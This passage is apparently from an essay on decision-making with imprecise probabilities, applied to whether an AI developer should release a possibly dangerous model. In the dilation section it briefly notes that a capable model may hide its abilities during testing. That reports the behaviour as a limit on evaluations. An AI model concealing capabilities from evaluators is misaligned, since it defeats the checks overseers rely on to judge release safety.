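Every probability is below 60% or above 40%, so anyone with a single credence will take at least one bet. But suppose someone's credence is the range from 10% to 80%. Bet A has a positive expected value at some probabilities in that range and a negative one at others, so it seems that she may refuse it. The same is true of bet B. She may then refuse both and gain nothing, although taking both would have given her $5 whatever the weather.

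A developer could make the same mistake. Suppose launching a product gains 15 if a model is harmless and loses 10 if it is dangerous, while funding defences against misuse loses 10 if the model is harmless and gains 15 if it is dangerous. A board that considered the two proposals at separate meetings could reject each as too uncertain, even though approving both would gain 5 whether or not the model is dangerous.

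Some defenders of ranges accept the result. Isaac Levi did not think the two choices had to fit the same probability. Teddy Seidenfeld reported that a general had defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet, and answered that "cowards may be rational". Elga thinks refusing both bets is plainly irrational, though he admits he has no further argument for this. Elga's view seems right when someone knows all about both offers when choosing.

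Another response is to bet as if the credence were the midpoint of the range, here 45%. This avoids the mistake, but the person must then value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45. It is odd that evidence too vague to support a credence of exactly 45% should support a price of exactly $45. Under a different proposal, the person's choice narrows the range, so refusing bet A leaves her with a credence of 60% to 80% and makes bet B attractive. Elga objects that putting on a raincoat would then make someone confident of rain, although what she wears is no evidence about the weather.

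The more promising replies apply to the two choices together. On one version, refusing either A or B alone is permissible, but refusing both is not. On another, whoever refuses A must plan to accept B and then keep to the plan. Elga objects with the example of Sally, who has a wide range of probabilities for rain and cares only about money. If Sally has already refused A, accepting B will win her $15 or lose her $10, exactly as if nobody had ever offered her A. Yet under both replies, she must accept B if she has refused A, but may refuse B if she was never offered A. A past choice can therefore bind her even though it makes no difference to anything she cares about.

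Another reply is that she can plan ahead. Suppose she judges each option by its lowest expected gain across the range, a version of Wald's worst-case rule. If she has accepted A, she will add B, because the two bets together guarantee her $5, while A alone could mean an expected loss of $5. If she has refused A, she will refuse B too, because it could mean an expected loss of $7.50. She can work this out when she considers A, so she sees that she is choosing between $5 and nothing, and she takes both bets. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) conceded that his argument fails against the worst-case rule, but noted that people who follow it will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information.

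Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, disputes the assumption that the agent can foresee her own choice. People who seem to lack a precise credence waver when offered a bet at a price within their range, and may decide on a whim. Similarly, someone who has glimpsed a jar of sweets can say whether it holds at least 150, but could easily have given the other answer. If the agent's choice about B would be a whim, she can't predict it when she considers A, so the reasoning can't begin. Mahtani finds that the replies based on plans and sequences survive this difficulty, although Elga's objections still need an answer.

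Sally's case is a weaker objection when an institution uses ranges than when an individual does. Elga has to assume that Sally doesn't mind breaking a plan, but a company that has published its plan usually does mind, because customers and regulators will notice. A company that has written down how it will make later choices can also predict them better than a wavering individual can. So a developer can use ranges and avoid the problem Elga describes by considering related decisions together, which is a real but not very demanding constraint.

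Elga's conclusion also leaves room for disagreement. He holds that a perfectly rational person has a precise credence, but not that the evidence always determines which one. Two perfectly rational people could look at the same tests, and one could put p at 2% and the other at 20%. An official who consulted both and had no reason to trust one more than the other would still have something like a range.

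### Arbitrary ends

The case for ranges began with the objection that any single number would be arbitrary. Carr argues that the choice of range is arbitrary too. If the evidence about the stranger's bag is too vague to favour 44% over 78%, it is also too vague to favour the range from 20% to 80% over the range from 20% to 80.001%.

Carr considers three replies that a defender of ranges could make. The first is that both ranges are permissible, but then a defender of single numbers can equally say that several single numbers are permissible, and ranges lose their advantage. The second is that the only permissible range is 0 to 1 unless someone knows the objective chances. People almost never know those, so nearly every uncertain belief would become completely uninformative. The third is that the ends of the range are blurred, with values near the edge counting for less than values in the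 middle. Carr thinks this is the best of the three, but that it undermines the case for ranges. Weights on the values look just like credences about which probability the evidence supports, and anyone who has those can average them into a single number.

She proposes that a person facing vague evidence should keep a precise credence while being uncertain whether it is the rational one. She does not say which number to pick, because she thinks a person in that position should withhold judgement about that. Her proposal therefore answers the philosophical argument better than it helps the developer, who still has to find a number.

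DiGiovanni grants that the exact endpoints of a range are arbitrary, since beliefs are vaguer than any formal model of them, but replies that having to make some choices arbitrarily is no reason to make them all that way. Someone who can't say how to balance the evidence about AI often can't say how much weight each way of balancing it deserves either. If she averages them anyway, the result hides that she had no good reason for her weights.

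Arbitrariness in the ends of a range matters to a decision when an end could fall on either side of the break-even probability, here 1.1%. A developer who can't tell whether her range runs from 5% to 20% or from 4% to 22% should add stronger safeguards in either case. But if she can't tell whether the lower end is 1% or 1.2%, the choice between them may settle the decision, and she should say so rather than base the decision on a rounded figure.

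### Dilation

Evidence normally makes opinions more definite, but it can make an opinion represented by a credal set less definite. Philosophers call this dilation, and Roger White gave the best-known example. Someone who knows whether a claim is true paints over both faces of a fair coin. He then writes the claim on one face and its negation on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. An onlooker knows all this but has no idea whether the claim is true. Her credence in heads is exactly 50%, and her credence in the claim is the whole range from 0% to 100%. He tosses the coin, and it lands with the claim facing up.

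The coin has now landed heads if and only if the claim is true. Take any member of her set and let x be the probability it gives the claim. The coin could show the claim in two ways:

- The claim is true and the coin landed heads, with probability x × ½.
- The claim is false and the coin landed tails, with probability (1 − x) × ½.

These add up to ½, so the probability of heads, given what she saw, is (x × ½) ÷ ½, which is x. Since x takes every value from 0 to 1 across the set, her credence in heads now covers that range. If the negation had landed face up, the answer would have been 1 − x, which covers the same range. She therefore knew before she looked that either result would replace her precise, well-founded credence of ½ in heads with the full range from 0 to 1. White took this as a reason to give the claim 50% from the start, which would have kept her credence in heads at ½.

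Defenders reply that the result is correct. Once she has seen the coin, she knows that it landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so she can't have a better-founded opinion about one than about the other. This is a convincing account of her evidence, but it causes trouble when she acts. Suppose she can pay 45 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed heads. Before she looks, every member of her set gives the ticket an expected gain of 5 cents. After she looks, the expected gain could be anything from −45 to 55 cents, and if she goes by the worst case she will refuse the ticket. Foreseeing this, she would pay a few cents not to look, which is the cost Elga pointed out. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2011) analyses such problems as games against a bookmaker who chooses a distribution from the set. It matters whether he must choose before the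 new information arrives or can wait until afterwards.

Something similar could happen in model testing, where it looks less strange. Suppose a developer has good grounds for putting p at exactly 5%. She then runs a new test that gives the right answer somewhere between 40% and 99% of the time, for dangerous and harmless models alike. It could do worse than chance because a capable model may hide what it can do. If the test raises an alarm, her credence becomes a range from about 3% to 84%. If it does not, the range is from about 0.05% to 7%. Both results make her estimate less precise, but it would be reckless to ignore an alarm because nobody knows how good the test is. Her mistake was to run the test before finding out how reliable it was.

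### Ranges that cannot learn

Ordinary updating never narrows a range from 0 to 1, which is a worse problem than dilation. Suppose the test from the earlier example, with alarm rates of 80% and 10%, stays quiet. The odds that the model is dangerous then fall to two ninths of what they were. A starting probability of 50% drops to about 18%, but one of about 82% drops to 50%, and one of about 99.8% drops to 99%. For every value between 0 and 1, some probability in the set drops to it, so the range is the same after this test and would be the same after ten more quiet tests.

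The result is very different if the developer starts with a slightly narrower range, 1% to 99%. If ten independent tests of this kind all come back negative, even the highest probability in her range falls below 0.003%.

This is awkward for anyone who would use the full range for the coin of unknown bias. If her set contains every possible opinion about the bias, it includes some that a thousand tosses would hardly change, and she will never learn how the coin tends to land. She could drop the opinions that fit the tosses poorly, but that is no longer ordinary updating, and she would have to decide how poor a fit is too poor. She could also begin with a narrower set, but that brings back Carr's question of where the set should end. Martin's view that complete ignorance is rare helps somewhat, since most developers can honestly exclude the extremes. Those who say they can't should explain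 what result would change their minds.

### Holding a range to account

People can check a forecaster who gives single numbers. They commonly use the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes there is a 60% chance of rain and reports 60% expects a score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. If she exaggerates and reports 100%, she expects 0.4. Statisticians call the Brier score strictly proper because a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability she believes.

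No scoring rule gives forecasters the same incentive to report ranges honestly. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011) that no strictly proper score rates a lower and an upper probability with a single real number. Singh and colleagues prove a version with a simple explanation. Suppose a forecaster's credence is the range from 50% to 70%. To reward her for reporting it honestly, a rule must give the range an expected score at least as good as any other report's, whichever probability in the range is used to calculate the expectation. Calculated at 60%, the range must therefore score at least as well as a report of 60%. No rule can meet this requirement while also giving someone whose credence is exactly 60% a strictly better expected score for reporting 60% than for reporting the range.

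The result is a particular problem for Joyce, who has also argued that closeness to the truth makes credences rational. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a generalised version of the theorem to argue that he can't keep both that view and his defence of ranges.

Asking the forecaster for a single number and scoring it does not solve the problem. In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025) work out which numbers she could report under different decision rules. If she may report any number that is best under some probability in her set, the permitted reports match the set exactly, but an official who receives one report learns only one member of the set. If she follows the worst-case rule under the Brier score, she reports 50% whenever her range includes it, and otherwise the end of the range nearest to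 50%. She would report 50% for a range of 10% to 80%, and 15% for a range of 1% to 15%.

Singh and colleagues found a way to reward honest ranges by involving the person who will use them. She tells the forecaster that, after receiving his report, she will randomly choose how to weight the probabilities in it. She then acts on the weighted average and pays him a share of what she gains. Because he doesn't know which weighting she will use, he can't tailor his report to it. However, the method requires someone to let chance influence a real decision, and it works only if small differences in probability call for different actions. If there were just three ways of handling a model, reports of 5% to 20% and 6% to 19% would always lead to stronger safeguards and earn the same payment.

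Checking a long series of forecasts is easier. If a calibrated forecaster gives 60% to each of 100 events, about 60 of them should happen. If she gives each event a range of 1% to 15%, a natural test is whether between 1 and 15 of them happen. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, develops a weaker standard of calibration for ranges, which a forecaster is certain to meet if she always says "between 0 and 1". That range also protects her from losing money in bets. As Schervish and colleagues point out, someone who will buy a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens only for nothing, and sell it only for $1, can't lose, even to an opponent who knows the outcome, but nobody learns anything about her opinion.

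A forecaster is harder to prove wrong when she gives a wide range instead of a single number. How much this matters depends on how many of her forecasts can ever be checked. If she gives a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and the model turns out to have it, that result alone does not refute her forecast. The advantage of single numbers shows only over a long record of forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues found that the field of AI has hardly begun to build one.

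### When a range amounts to silence

A range helps with a decision if it rules out at least one option, and its width is a poor guide to whether it does. In the worked example, a range of 2% to 29% is very wide, but stronger safeguards are best throughout it. A range of 0.9% to 1.3% is very narrow but does not settle the choice between ordinary and stronger safeguards, although that choice matters little because the wrong one would add less than 2 units of expected loss. A range of 1% to 31% excludes more than two thirds of the scale, but each of the three options is best somewhere within it. For that release, it gives no more guidance than withholding an estimate would, and that lack of guidance could lead to a large loss, since the ordinary release has an expected loss of 310 at the upper end.

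The same range can settle one decision and not another. A range of 1% to 15% does not quite settle a public release, because its lower end falls just below the 1.1% threshold. It does settle the decision for the company that will use the model only on a closed network, because stronger safeguards become worthwhile there at about 22%, so the ordinary release is best across the whole range. Evaluators who publish a range without knowing who will use it can't tell whether it will settle the user's decision. That is a reason for them to publish the ends as exactly as they honestly can, rather than a phrase such as "low but uncertain".

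A range can also show how much more testing a decision needs. If the developer starts from the same range of 1% to 15% and uses the test with alarm rates of 80% and 10%, one quiet result lowers the range to about 0.2% to 3.8%, which still includes 1.1%. A second, independent quiet result lowers it to about 0.05% to 0.9%, and the ordinary release is then best across the whole range. If the first test raises an alarm instead, the range becomes about 7% to 59%, which rules out the ordinary release but leaves the developer to choose between stronger safeguards and holding back. She can work all of this out before running either test. A developer who says only "between 0 and 1" can't, because no test result would change that range.

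## Rules for choosing when only a range is given

A developer who has only a range for p needs no special rule if one option is best throughout that range. Suppose her range is 2% to 20%. At 2%, the expected losses in the worked example are 20 for the ordinary release, 12 for stronger safeguards and 40 for holding back. At 20%, they are 200, 30 and 40. Stronger safeguards are best at both ends, and because each expected loss is linear in p, an option that is best at both ends is also best everywhere in between.

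She could miss this if she compared only the ranges of expected loss, which are 20 to 200 for the ordinary release and 12 to 30 for stronger safeguards. The ordinary release has an expected loss of 20 only if p is 2%, and at 2% the expected loss with safeguards is 12, so the overlap between the ranges doesn't mean the ordinary release could be the better choice. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) discusses a rule called interval dominance, which discards an option only if its whole range of results is worse than another option's. The rule is quick to calculate and useful as a first screen, but here it would fail to discard the ordinary release.

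A range of 5% to 50% is harder, because it includes the 30% at which stronger safeguards and holding back break even.

### Four rules

Let L(a, p) be the expected loss of option a when the probability of danger is p. Four rules for choosing with a range are common in the literature.

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Worst-case loss | Choose the option a with the smallest value of max L(a, p), taking the maximum over every p in the range |
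| Worst-case regret | Choose the option a with the smallest value of max [L(a, p) − min L(b, p)], taking the maximum over every p in the range and the minimum over every option b |
| Levi's rule | Permit a if, at some p in the range, L(a, p) ≤ L(b, p) for every option b |
| Maximality | Forbid a only if some option b has L(b, p) < L(a, p) at every p in the range |

The worst-case loss rule applies Wald's cautious rule to expected losses. Regret, an idea of the statistician Leonard Savage, is how far an option falls short of the best one available. Isaac Levi's rule is also called E-admissibility, where the E stands for "expectation". If the range shrinks to a single number, all four rules lead to the option with the lowest expected loss.

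With p between 5% and 50%, the figures are:

| Option | Expected loss at 5% | Expected loss at 50% | Worst-case loss | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary release | 50 | 500 | 500 | 460 |
| Stronger safeguards | 15 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Hold the model back | 40 | 40 | 40 | 25 |

Holding back has the smaller worst-case loss, at 40 against 60 for stronger safeguards. An option's regret is its loss minus the loss of the best option at the same probability. Regret is always greatest at one end of the range, so the developer needs to check only the two ends. At 5%, stronger safeguards are best, with a loss of 15, so holding back has a regret of 40 − 15, or 25. At 50%, holding back is best, with a loss of 40, so stronger safeguards have a regret of 60 − 40, or 20. Stronger safeguards therefore have the smaller worst-case regret.

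Levi's rule permits both stronger safeguards and holding back, because stronger safeguards are best when p is between 5% and 30% and holding back is best when p is between 30% and 50%. Maximality also permits both. All four rules rule out the ordinary release, which is worse than stronger safeguards at every p in the range.

### Levi's rule and maximality

Maximality permits an option if it does at least as well as each rival at some p, which can differ from rival to rival. Levi's rule permits an option only if it does at least as well as all its rivals at a single p. The two rules always agree when there are only two options.

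*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, gives a small example in which Levi's rule and maximality differ. An event has a probability p between 25% and 75%. One bet pays 1 if the event happens, another pays 1 if it doesn't, and a third option pays 0.4 for certain. The expected gains are p, 1 − p and 0.4. Either p or 1 − p is always at least 0.5, so the sure payment is never best, and Levi's rule forbids it. But the first bet is worth less than 0.4 when p is below 40%, and the second when p is above 60%. Neither bet beats the sure payment across the whole range, so maximality permits it.

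The worst-case rule selects the sure payment, because its lowest expected gain is 0.4 and each bet's is 0.25. That looks like a mistake if the person can toss a fair coin to decide which bet to take, because her expected gain would then be 0.5 whatever p is. Troffaes finds an option with the same defect in a larger example and suggests that perhaps it should not count as optimal.

Maximality and Levi's rule can disagree about compromises. The weak safeguards, with an expected loss of 35 + 500p, beat the ordinary release only when p is above 7% and beat holding the model back only when p is below 1%. Suppose those are the only two alternatives and p is known only to lie between 0.5% and 10%. Neither alternative beats the weak safeguards across the whole range, so maximality permits them. Levi's rule forbids them because they are not the best option at any p. A board that drew lots, with a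 30% chance of releasing the model and a 70% chance of holding it back, would have an expected loss of 28 + 300p, which is lower than that of the weak safeguards at every p. No board should decide a release by lottery, but members who vote for the compromise need some reason other than its expected loss.

### Worst cases and extreme values

In 1989, the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the worst-case rule its best-known foundation. They proved that a person's preferences meet certain conditions exactly when she chooses as if she had a set of probabilities and judged each option by its lowest expected value in that set. Most of the conditions are standard, such as being able to rank any two options. The distinctive one is uncertainty aversion, which means that if she likes two options equally, she likes a mixture of them at least as much. A half-and-half mixture of the two bets above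 is worth 0.5 whether or not the event happens, so a cautious person might prefer it to either bet alone. Gilboa and Schmeidler also weakened the standard condition that mixing two options with the same third option never changes her preference between them. They required this only when the third option is a sure thing.

The theorem shows that this kind of caution is consistent, but not that anyone ought to be cautious. Its set of probabilities comes from the person's choices and need not match her evidence. A developer whose tests leave p anywhere between 5% and 50% could meet all the theorem's conditions while choosing as if the range were 5% to 25%. She would then add stronger safeguards instead of holding the model back.

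Critics of the worst-case rule object that a single extreme value can determine the choice. In the worked example, a developer following the rule holds back whenever the upper end of her range is above 30%, however low the other end is. If the range is 0.1% to 31%, the worst-case loss is 41 with stronger safeguards and 40 with holding back. If she holds back, her loss is 1 unit lower than with stronger safeguards if p is 31%, but 39 units higher than with an ordinary release if p is 0.1%. If she builds her range from the opinions of several experts, the most pessimistic expert's estimate determines her choice.

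Defenders can reply that a range should include an extreme value only if the evidence doesn't rule it out, and that anyone who finds 31% incredible should remove it. This is fair, but it makes the decision depend on where the range ends, which Carr argued was arbitrary. Defenders could instead soften the rule by adopting the economist Leonid Hurwicz's proposal to weigh each option's worst case against its best. If w is the weight on the worst case, then for the range of 5% to 50%, stronger safeguards score 60w + 15(1 − w), or 15 + 45w, and holding back scores 40. Lower scores are better, so the developer should choose the safeguards if w is below about 56%. She can't find the right w by testing the model, because w measures her own caution, but she could publish her figure and use it for every release.

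The worst-case rule is easier to defend when the worst case is ruinous, since later successes cannot make up for it. Knight exempted such decisions for the same reason. In the worked example, the rule guards against a difference of 20 units at the top of the range, which a company that releases many models could probably absorb.

### Regret and the list of options

The regrets of 20 and 25 compare the developer with someone who knows p but not whether the model is dangerous. Savage originally compared each option with the best choice for someone who knows that too. If the model is harmless, the best choice is the ordinary release, which has no loss, so the regret is 10 for stronger safeguards and 40 for holding back. If the model is dangerous, the best choice is holding back, so the regret is 70 for stronger safeguards and 0 for holding back. The expected regret is therefore 10 + 60p for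 stronger safeguards and 40 − 40p for holding back. For p between 5% and 50%, the largest expected regret is 40 for stronger safeguards and 38 for holding back, so holding back is slightly better by this rule.

The first comparison suits a developer who could have consulted better forecasters, and the second suits one whose critics will judge her once the truth is known. The two give opposite answers, so she should choose between them before calculating.

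Regret also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the developer could keep the model in-house and let a government agency use it to prepare defences against misuse. The loss would be 60 if the model is harmless and zero if it is dangerous, because the improved defences would make up for the lost benefits. The expected loss is 60 − 60p, or 57 at 5% and 30 at 50%. Under the first way of measuring regret, the best available loss at 50% is now 30 instead of 40, so the worst-case regret of stronger safeguards rises from 20 to 30. Holding back stays at 25, and the new option has a worst-case regret of 42. The developer should now hold the model back instead of adding safeguards, although the only change is the addition of an option that she rejects.

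This can't happen under the worst-case loss rule because, as Schervish and colleagues point out, the rule ranks options without regard to the alternatives. Levi's rule does depend on which options are available. This is less troubling, because adding an option can make a permitted one forbidden but can never make a forbidden one permitted.

Someone who favours the regret rule can answer that people should judge a choice partly by the available alternatives. An ordinary release is harder to excuse when a company has stronger safeguards ready and leaves them unused. This is a reasonable case for considering the other options, but it doesn't justify letting an option that nobody wants change the result. Anyone who controls a board's agenda could add such an option to swing the decision. The board can protect itself by fixing the list of options in advance and checking whether its choice stays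 the same when it removes the ones it rejected.

### When everything is permitted

Levi's rule and maximality never recommend more than the range supports, so they may give no guidance. The range of 1% to 31% includes values that favour each of the three original options, so both rules permit all three. A developer who already wanted an ordinary release could proceed and truthfully say that her decision rule allowed it.

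These rules can also reward ignorance. Troffaes notes that they permit fewer options as the set of probabilities shrinks. That is sensible in a theory, but it gives a company that wants to keep its options open a reason not to find out more. The worst-case rule gives the opposite incentive. With a range of 1% to 31%, it favours holding the model back. If the developer then runs the test with alarm rates of 80% and 10% and it raises no alarm, her range falls to between about 0.2% and 9%. Stronger safeguards now have a worst-case loss of 19, and she can release the model with them.

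Defenders of permissive rules can reply that a rule should not single out one option when the evidence does not favour one. The choice can then be based on other considerations. Levi added further tests for the options that pass his first one, such as comparing their security, or how bad their worst outcomes are. In the worked example, that would mean holding the model back, since doing so loses 40 whatever the truth is. This differs from using the worst-case rule from the start, because Levi's second test can't bring back an option the first excluded, such as the sure payment of 0.4. The economist Truman Bewley proposed keeping the default unless a change is better at every probability in the set.

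The reply is a good account of what the developer knows. Someone who has to approve her decision needs more, because the developer probably has a financial interest in one of the permitted options. If she uses a rule that permits several options, she should commit to a second rule for choosing among them, and do so before she sees the test results.

### The rules in simulated bets

Radzvilas and colleagues tested nine ways of deciding with a set of probabilities against a player that used a single probability to maximise its expected winnings. They simulated tosses of coins that landed heads 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% or 10% of the time, without giving the players the coin's bias. In each of 1,000 games, a player saw four more tosses and could then sit out or bet on the next one at randomly varying odds. The single-probability player began by treating every bias as equally likely, while the others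 began with sets of opinions ranging from a bias towards heads to a bias towards tails.

The single-probability player won more on average across the games and biases. Some rivals matched it at some biases, but none did better. It was also better at avoiding a net loss, even though caution is supposed to be the main attraction of the other rules. Even a few tosses contained useful information, and the players with wide sets were slower to use it. They made more bad bets, and when they sat out, they passed up winnings that could have covered their later losses.

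This is good evidence against using wide ranges for repeated decisions with quick feedback, but weaker evidence about releasing an AI model. A developer rarely sees a long series of similar cases with known results. Also, no player could lose more than 1 in any game, so none faced a loss too large to recover from in later games. Radzvilas and colleagues suggest that people who use sets of probabilities can improve their results by starting with narrower sets, though these represent their ignorance less faithfully.

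### Robust decision making

So far the developer has been unsure only about p. In practice she would also be unsure how much harm a dangerous model would do and how well her safeguards would work. Robust decision making, a method that researchers at RAND developed, deals with many such doubts at once. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it as running the usual analysis backwards. Instead of making a forecast and finding the best plan for it, analysts start with a plan and look for the conditions in which it would fail. The method has four steps:

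1. The people involved in the decision agree on their goals and list the possible plans and the uncertain factors.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time, and record how each plan performs.
3. They search the results for the few conditions that best distinguish the runs in which a plan fails from those in which it succeeds.
4. Everyone considers how to change the plan to cope with those conditions and whether the change is worth its cost, and then the process starts again.

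They continue until they settle on a robust option, meaning one that does acceptably well across the whole range of assumptions.

RAND used the method to help the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California. In 2005 the agency had adopted a long-range plan to increase its use of groundwater by 75% and of recycled water by 600%, without considering climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 simulated futures running to 2030, with different assumptions about the climate, the economy and the agency's ability to carry out its projects. The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of water shortages, was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures.

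The analysts then traced the failures to three of six uncertain factors, which mattered only in combination: a fall of at least 10% in rain and snow, a fall of at least 3% in the share of it that reached the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected. RAND next tried a version in which the agency would compare supply with demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. This version took the same immediate steps as the original but failed in only about 30 futures. The agency eventually chose it along with more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which lowered the number of failures to 25. A more ambitious package would have removed almost all the failures but was harder to carry out. Lempert and colleagues report that the plan won support even from local people who doubted climate change.

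The same method can be applied on a small scale to the release decision. Stronger safeguards were best for every p between 2% and 20%, but only if a dangerous model would do harm of 1000 and the safeguards would prevent 90% of it. Suppose instead that the harm could be 1000 or 2000, the safeguards could prevent 90% or 80% of it, and p could be 2% or 20%, which makes eight possible futures. If we count the safeguards as failing whenever they do worse than holding back, they fail in three of the eight, with expected losses of 50, 50 and 90. In all three, p is 20% and at least one of the other assumptions is unfavourable.

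The developer could revise her plan. Suppose that for an extra cost of 3 she can monitor how people use the model and withdraw it in time to avoid half the remaining harm. The new plan fails only when all three assumptions are unfavourable, in which case the expected loss is 53. In the mildest future the loss is 14 instead of 12. The plan would be no use if she had published the model for anyone to download, because she could not withdraw it.

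In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) proposes robust decision making for AI companies' safety policies. Mengesha argues that plans based on contested forecasts lead to deadlock when people cannot agree on the assumptions, or to overconfidence when they agree on wrong ones. Robust decision making tests plans against many futures, which would at least allow people who disagree about p to look for a plan they can all accept. However, the method needs a model that turns assumptions into outcomes. A water agency can build one from rainfall records and well-understood physics, but an AI developer has far less on which to base a simulation of how criminals would use a new system.

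### How judgements of likelihood return

Robust decision making appeals to people who want to avoid estimating probabilities, but its results are easy to mistake for probabilities. A plan that fails in 120 of 200 futures has a 60% chance of failing only if all the futures are equally likely. *The Benefits and Costs of Decarbonizing Costa Rica's Economy* (Groves, Syme et al., 2020) studies that country's plan to become carbon-neutral by 2050. RAND's *Costa Rica Leads the Way in Cutting Carbon Emissions* reports that the plan's costs exceeded its economic benefits in only 21 of 3,003 futures. This is encouraging, but for the same reason it doesn't show that the chance of a net loss is 0.7%.

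The counts depend on how analysts choose the futures. Suppose the developer compares stronger safeguards with holding back at evenly spaced values of p from 5% to 50%. The safeguards are better for about 56% of the values. If she extends the range to 60%, they are better for only about 45%, so a rule that picks the option that does best in most futures would now choose holding back. If she keeps the longer range but spaces the values by equal ratios, so that 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% are equally far apart, the share rises to about 72%. The results change even though she has learned nothing new about the model. The principle of indifference has the same weakness.

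Specialists in the method have found this to be a practical problem. In *Impact of Uncertainty Parameter Distribution on Robust Decision Making Outcomes*, Reis and Shortridge (2020) note that analysts must choose limits and distributions for the uncertain factors even when they are trying to avoid probabilities. *The deep uncertainties of designing scenarios to assess vulnerabilities under deep uncertainty* warns that assuming factors are uniformly distributed and independent, in order to be neutral, can bias which policies appear most robust. In *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* (2020), Quinn and colleagues examined water scarcity in the Upper Colorado River Basin with a focus on the historical record, then on climate change, then on evidence from the distant past, and concluded that such analyses may be less neutral than they seem.

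One response is to vary the weights openly. *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)* offers a way to check how much a plan's robustness changes under many different probability distributions over the futures. If the same plan comes out ahead under every distribution that anyone involved finds plausible, the original choice of futures did no harm. Otherwise, the people involved will still have to argue about how likely each future is.

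Another response is to leave likelihood until the end, when people know which judgements matter. Lempert and colleagues describe how this worked for terrorism insurance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial property against terrorism. Congress then promised to compensate them for very large losses if they offered cover again. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, the Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 uncertain factors over thousands of runs and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much of the uninsured losses a future Congress would choose to pay. The two agencies had assumed that Congress would pay nothing. At almost any other level of payment, renewing the law saved taxpayers money, and Congress renewed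 it.

This analysis still used probabilities, since one of its two main factors was the likelihood of a large attack, but it let people see whether their own view of that likelihood would change the answer. A developer could publish something similar for her model. With harm of 1000, stronger safeguards are better than holding back if p times the share of harm they fail to prevent is below 3%. An official who puts p at 20% then has to judge only whether the safeguards would prevent more than 85% of the harm.

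## Inaction, defaults and status-quo bias

An official who can't judge how much harm the safeguards would prevent may be unable to rank two options. Many people in that position keep to the default, which is whatever happens if nobody decides otherwise. The default appeals to anyone who would rather not give an opinion about p, because keeping to it seems to require none.

### Bewley's rule

The best-known formal defence of keeping to the default is Bewley's rule of leaving it only for an option that is better at every probability in the range. Bewley first circulated the theory behind the rule in 1986 and published it in *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002), where he called this reluctance to leave the default "inertia".

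Suppose that the developer's tests leave p anywhere between 0.1% and 5%.

| Option | Expected loss at 0.1% | Expected loss at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary release | 1 | 50 |
| Stronger safeguards | 10.1 | 15 |
| Hold the model back | 40 | 40 |

If the ordinary release is the default, perhaps because the company has announced a launch and prepared nothing else, she goes ahead with it, because both alternatives are better if the probability is 5% but worse if it is 0.1%. If stronger safeguards are the default, perhaps because the last model had them, she keeps them, because the ordinary release is worse at 5% and holding back is worse across the whole range. Two developers with the same evidence and the same losses can therefore follow the rule correctly and make different choices.

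The rule does sometimes require her to leave the default. If the default is holding back, she should switch to stronger safeguards, which have an expected loss below 40 across the whole range. But the rule doesn't depend on how much she might lose by keeping the default. If she keeps the ordinary release and p is 5%, her expected loss is 35 higher than with stronger safeguards. If she keeps stronger safeguards and p is 0.1%, it is only 9.1 higher than with the ordinary release. The worst-case regret rule does depend on this difference, and it selects stronger safeguards whatever the default.

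Bewley mainly wanted to explain economic behaviour, such as why people who disagree about the future rarely bet against each other. He argued that inertia is consistent with rationality but not required by it, since it would be equally rational to choose an option that one cannot compare with the default. A developer can cite him to argue that she may keep to her default under uncertainty, but not that she must.

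Inertia does protect her from one kind of mistake. Suppose she feels free to switch between any two options she can't compare. She starts with stronger safeguards and switches to the ordinary release. A supplier then offers her the same safeguards at a cost of 11 instead of 10, and she switches again, because she can't compare those with the ordinary release either. She now has what she started with at a higher price. Under Bewley's rule she would never have made the first switch.

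In the simplest version of the theory, the default is the person's existing plan, and inertia applies to alternatives she did not expect. For a developer who has planned a March launch, the default is therefore to launch, even though nobody outside the company can use the model yet. But Bewley shows that a person can't ignore alternatives she could have foreseen. In his example, someone borrows money without knowing whether her later income will be high or low, and there is a small chance that she will be able to insure against low income. If she ignores that chance when she borrows, she may see no reason to buy the insurance when it becomes available. Yet under every probability in her range, she would have done better to borrow slightly more and plan to buy a little insurance if she could.

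Inconclusive test results are easy to foresee, so Bewley's argument gives little support to a developer who made no plan for them and then keeps to her launch date because the results are inconclusive.

### Experiments on defaults

People also favour defaults when they know the odds, where Bewley's theory gives them no reason to. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave hypothetical decisions to 486 students, mostly first-year business students. Some saw a neutral list of options, while others saw the same list with one option described as the current arrangement.

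In one question, students divided a national road-safety budget between safer cars and safer roads. When the question did not mention current spending, 18% chose a 70–30 split in favour of cars. When that was the current split, 52% chose it. In another question, students decided how to invest an inheritance. Municipal bonds were the choice of 32% in the neutral version, 47% when the inheritance was already in those bonds, and 21% when it was in something else. The researchers told the students that switching would cost almost nothing, and gave the returns or the odds for each investment.

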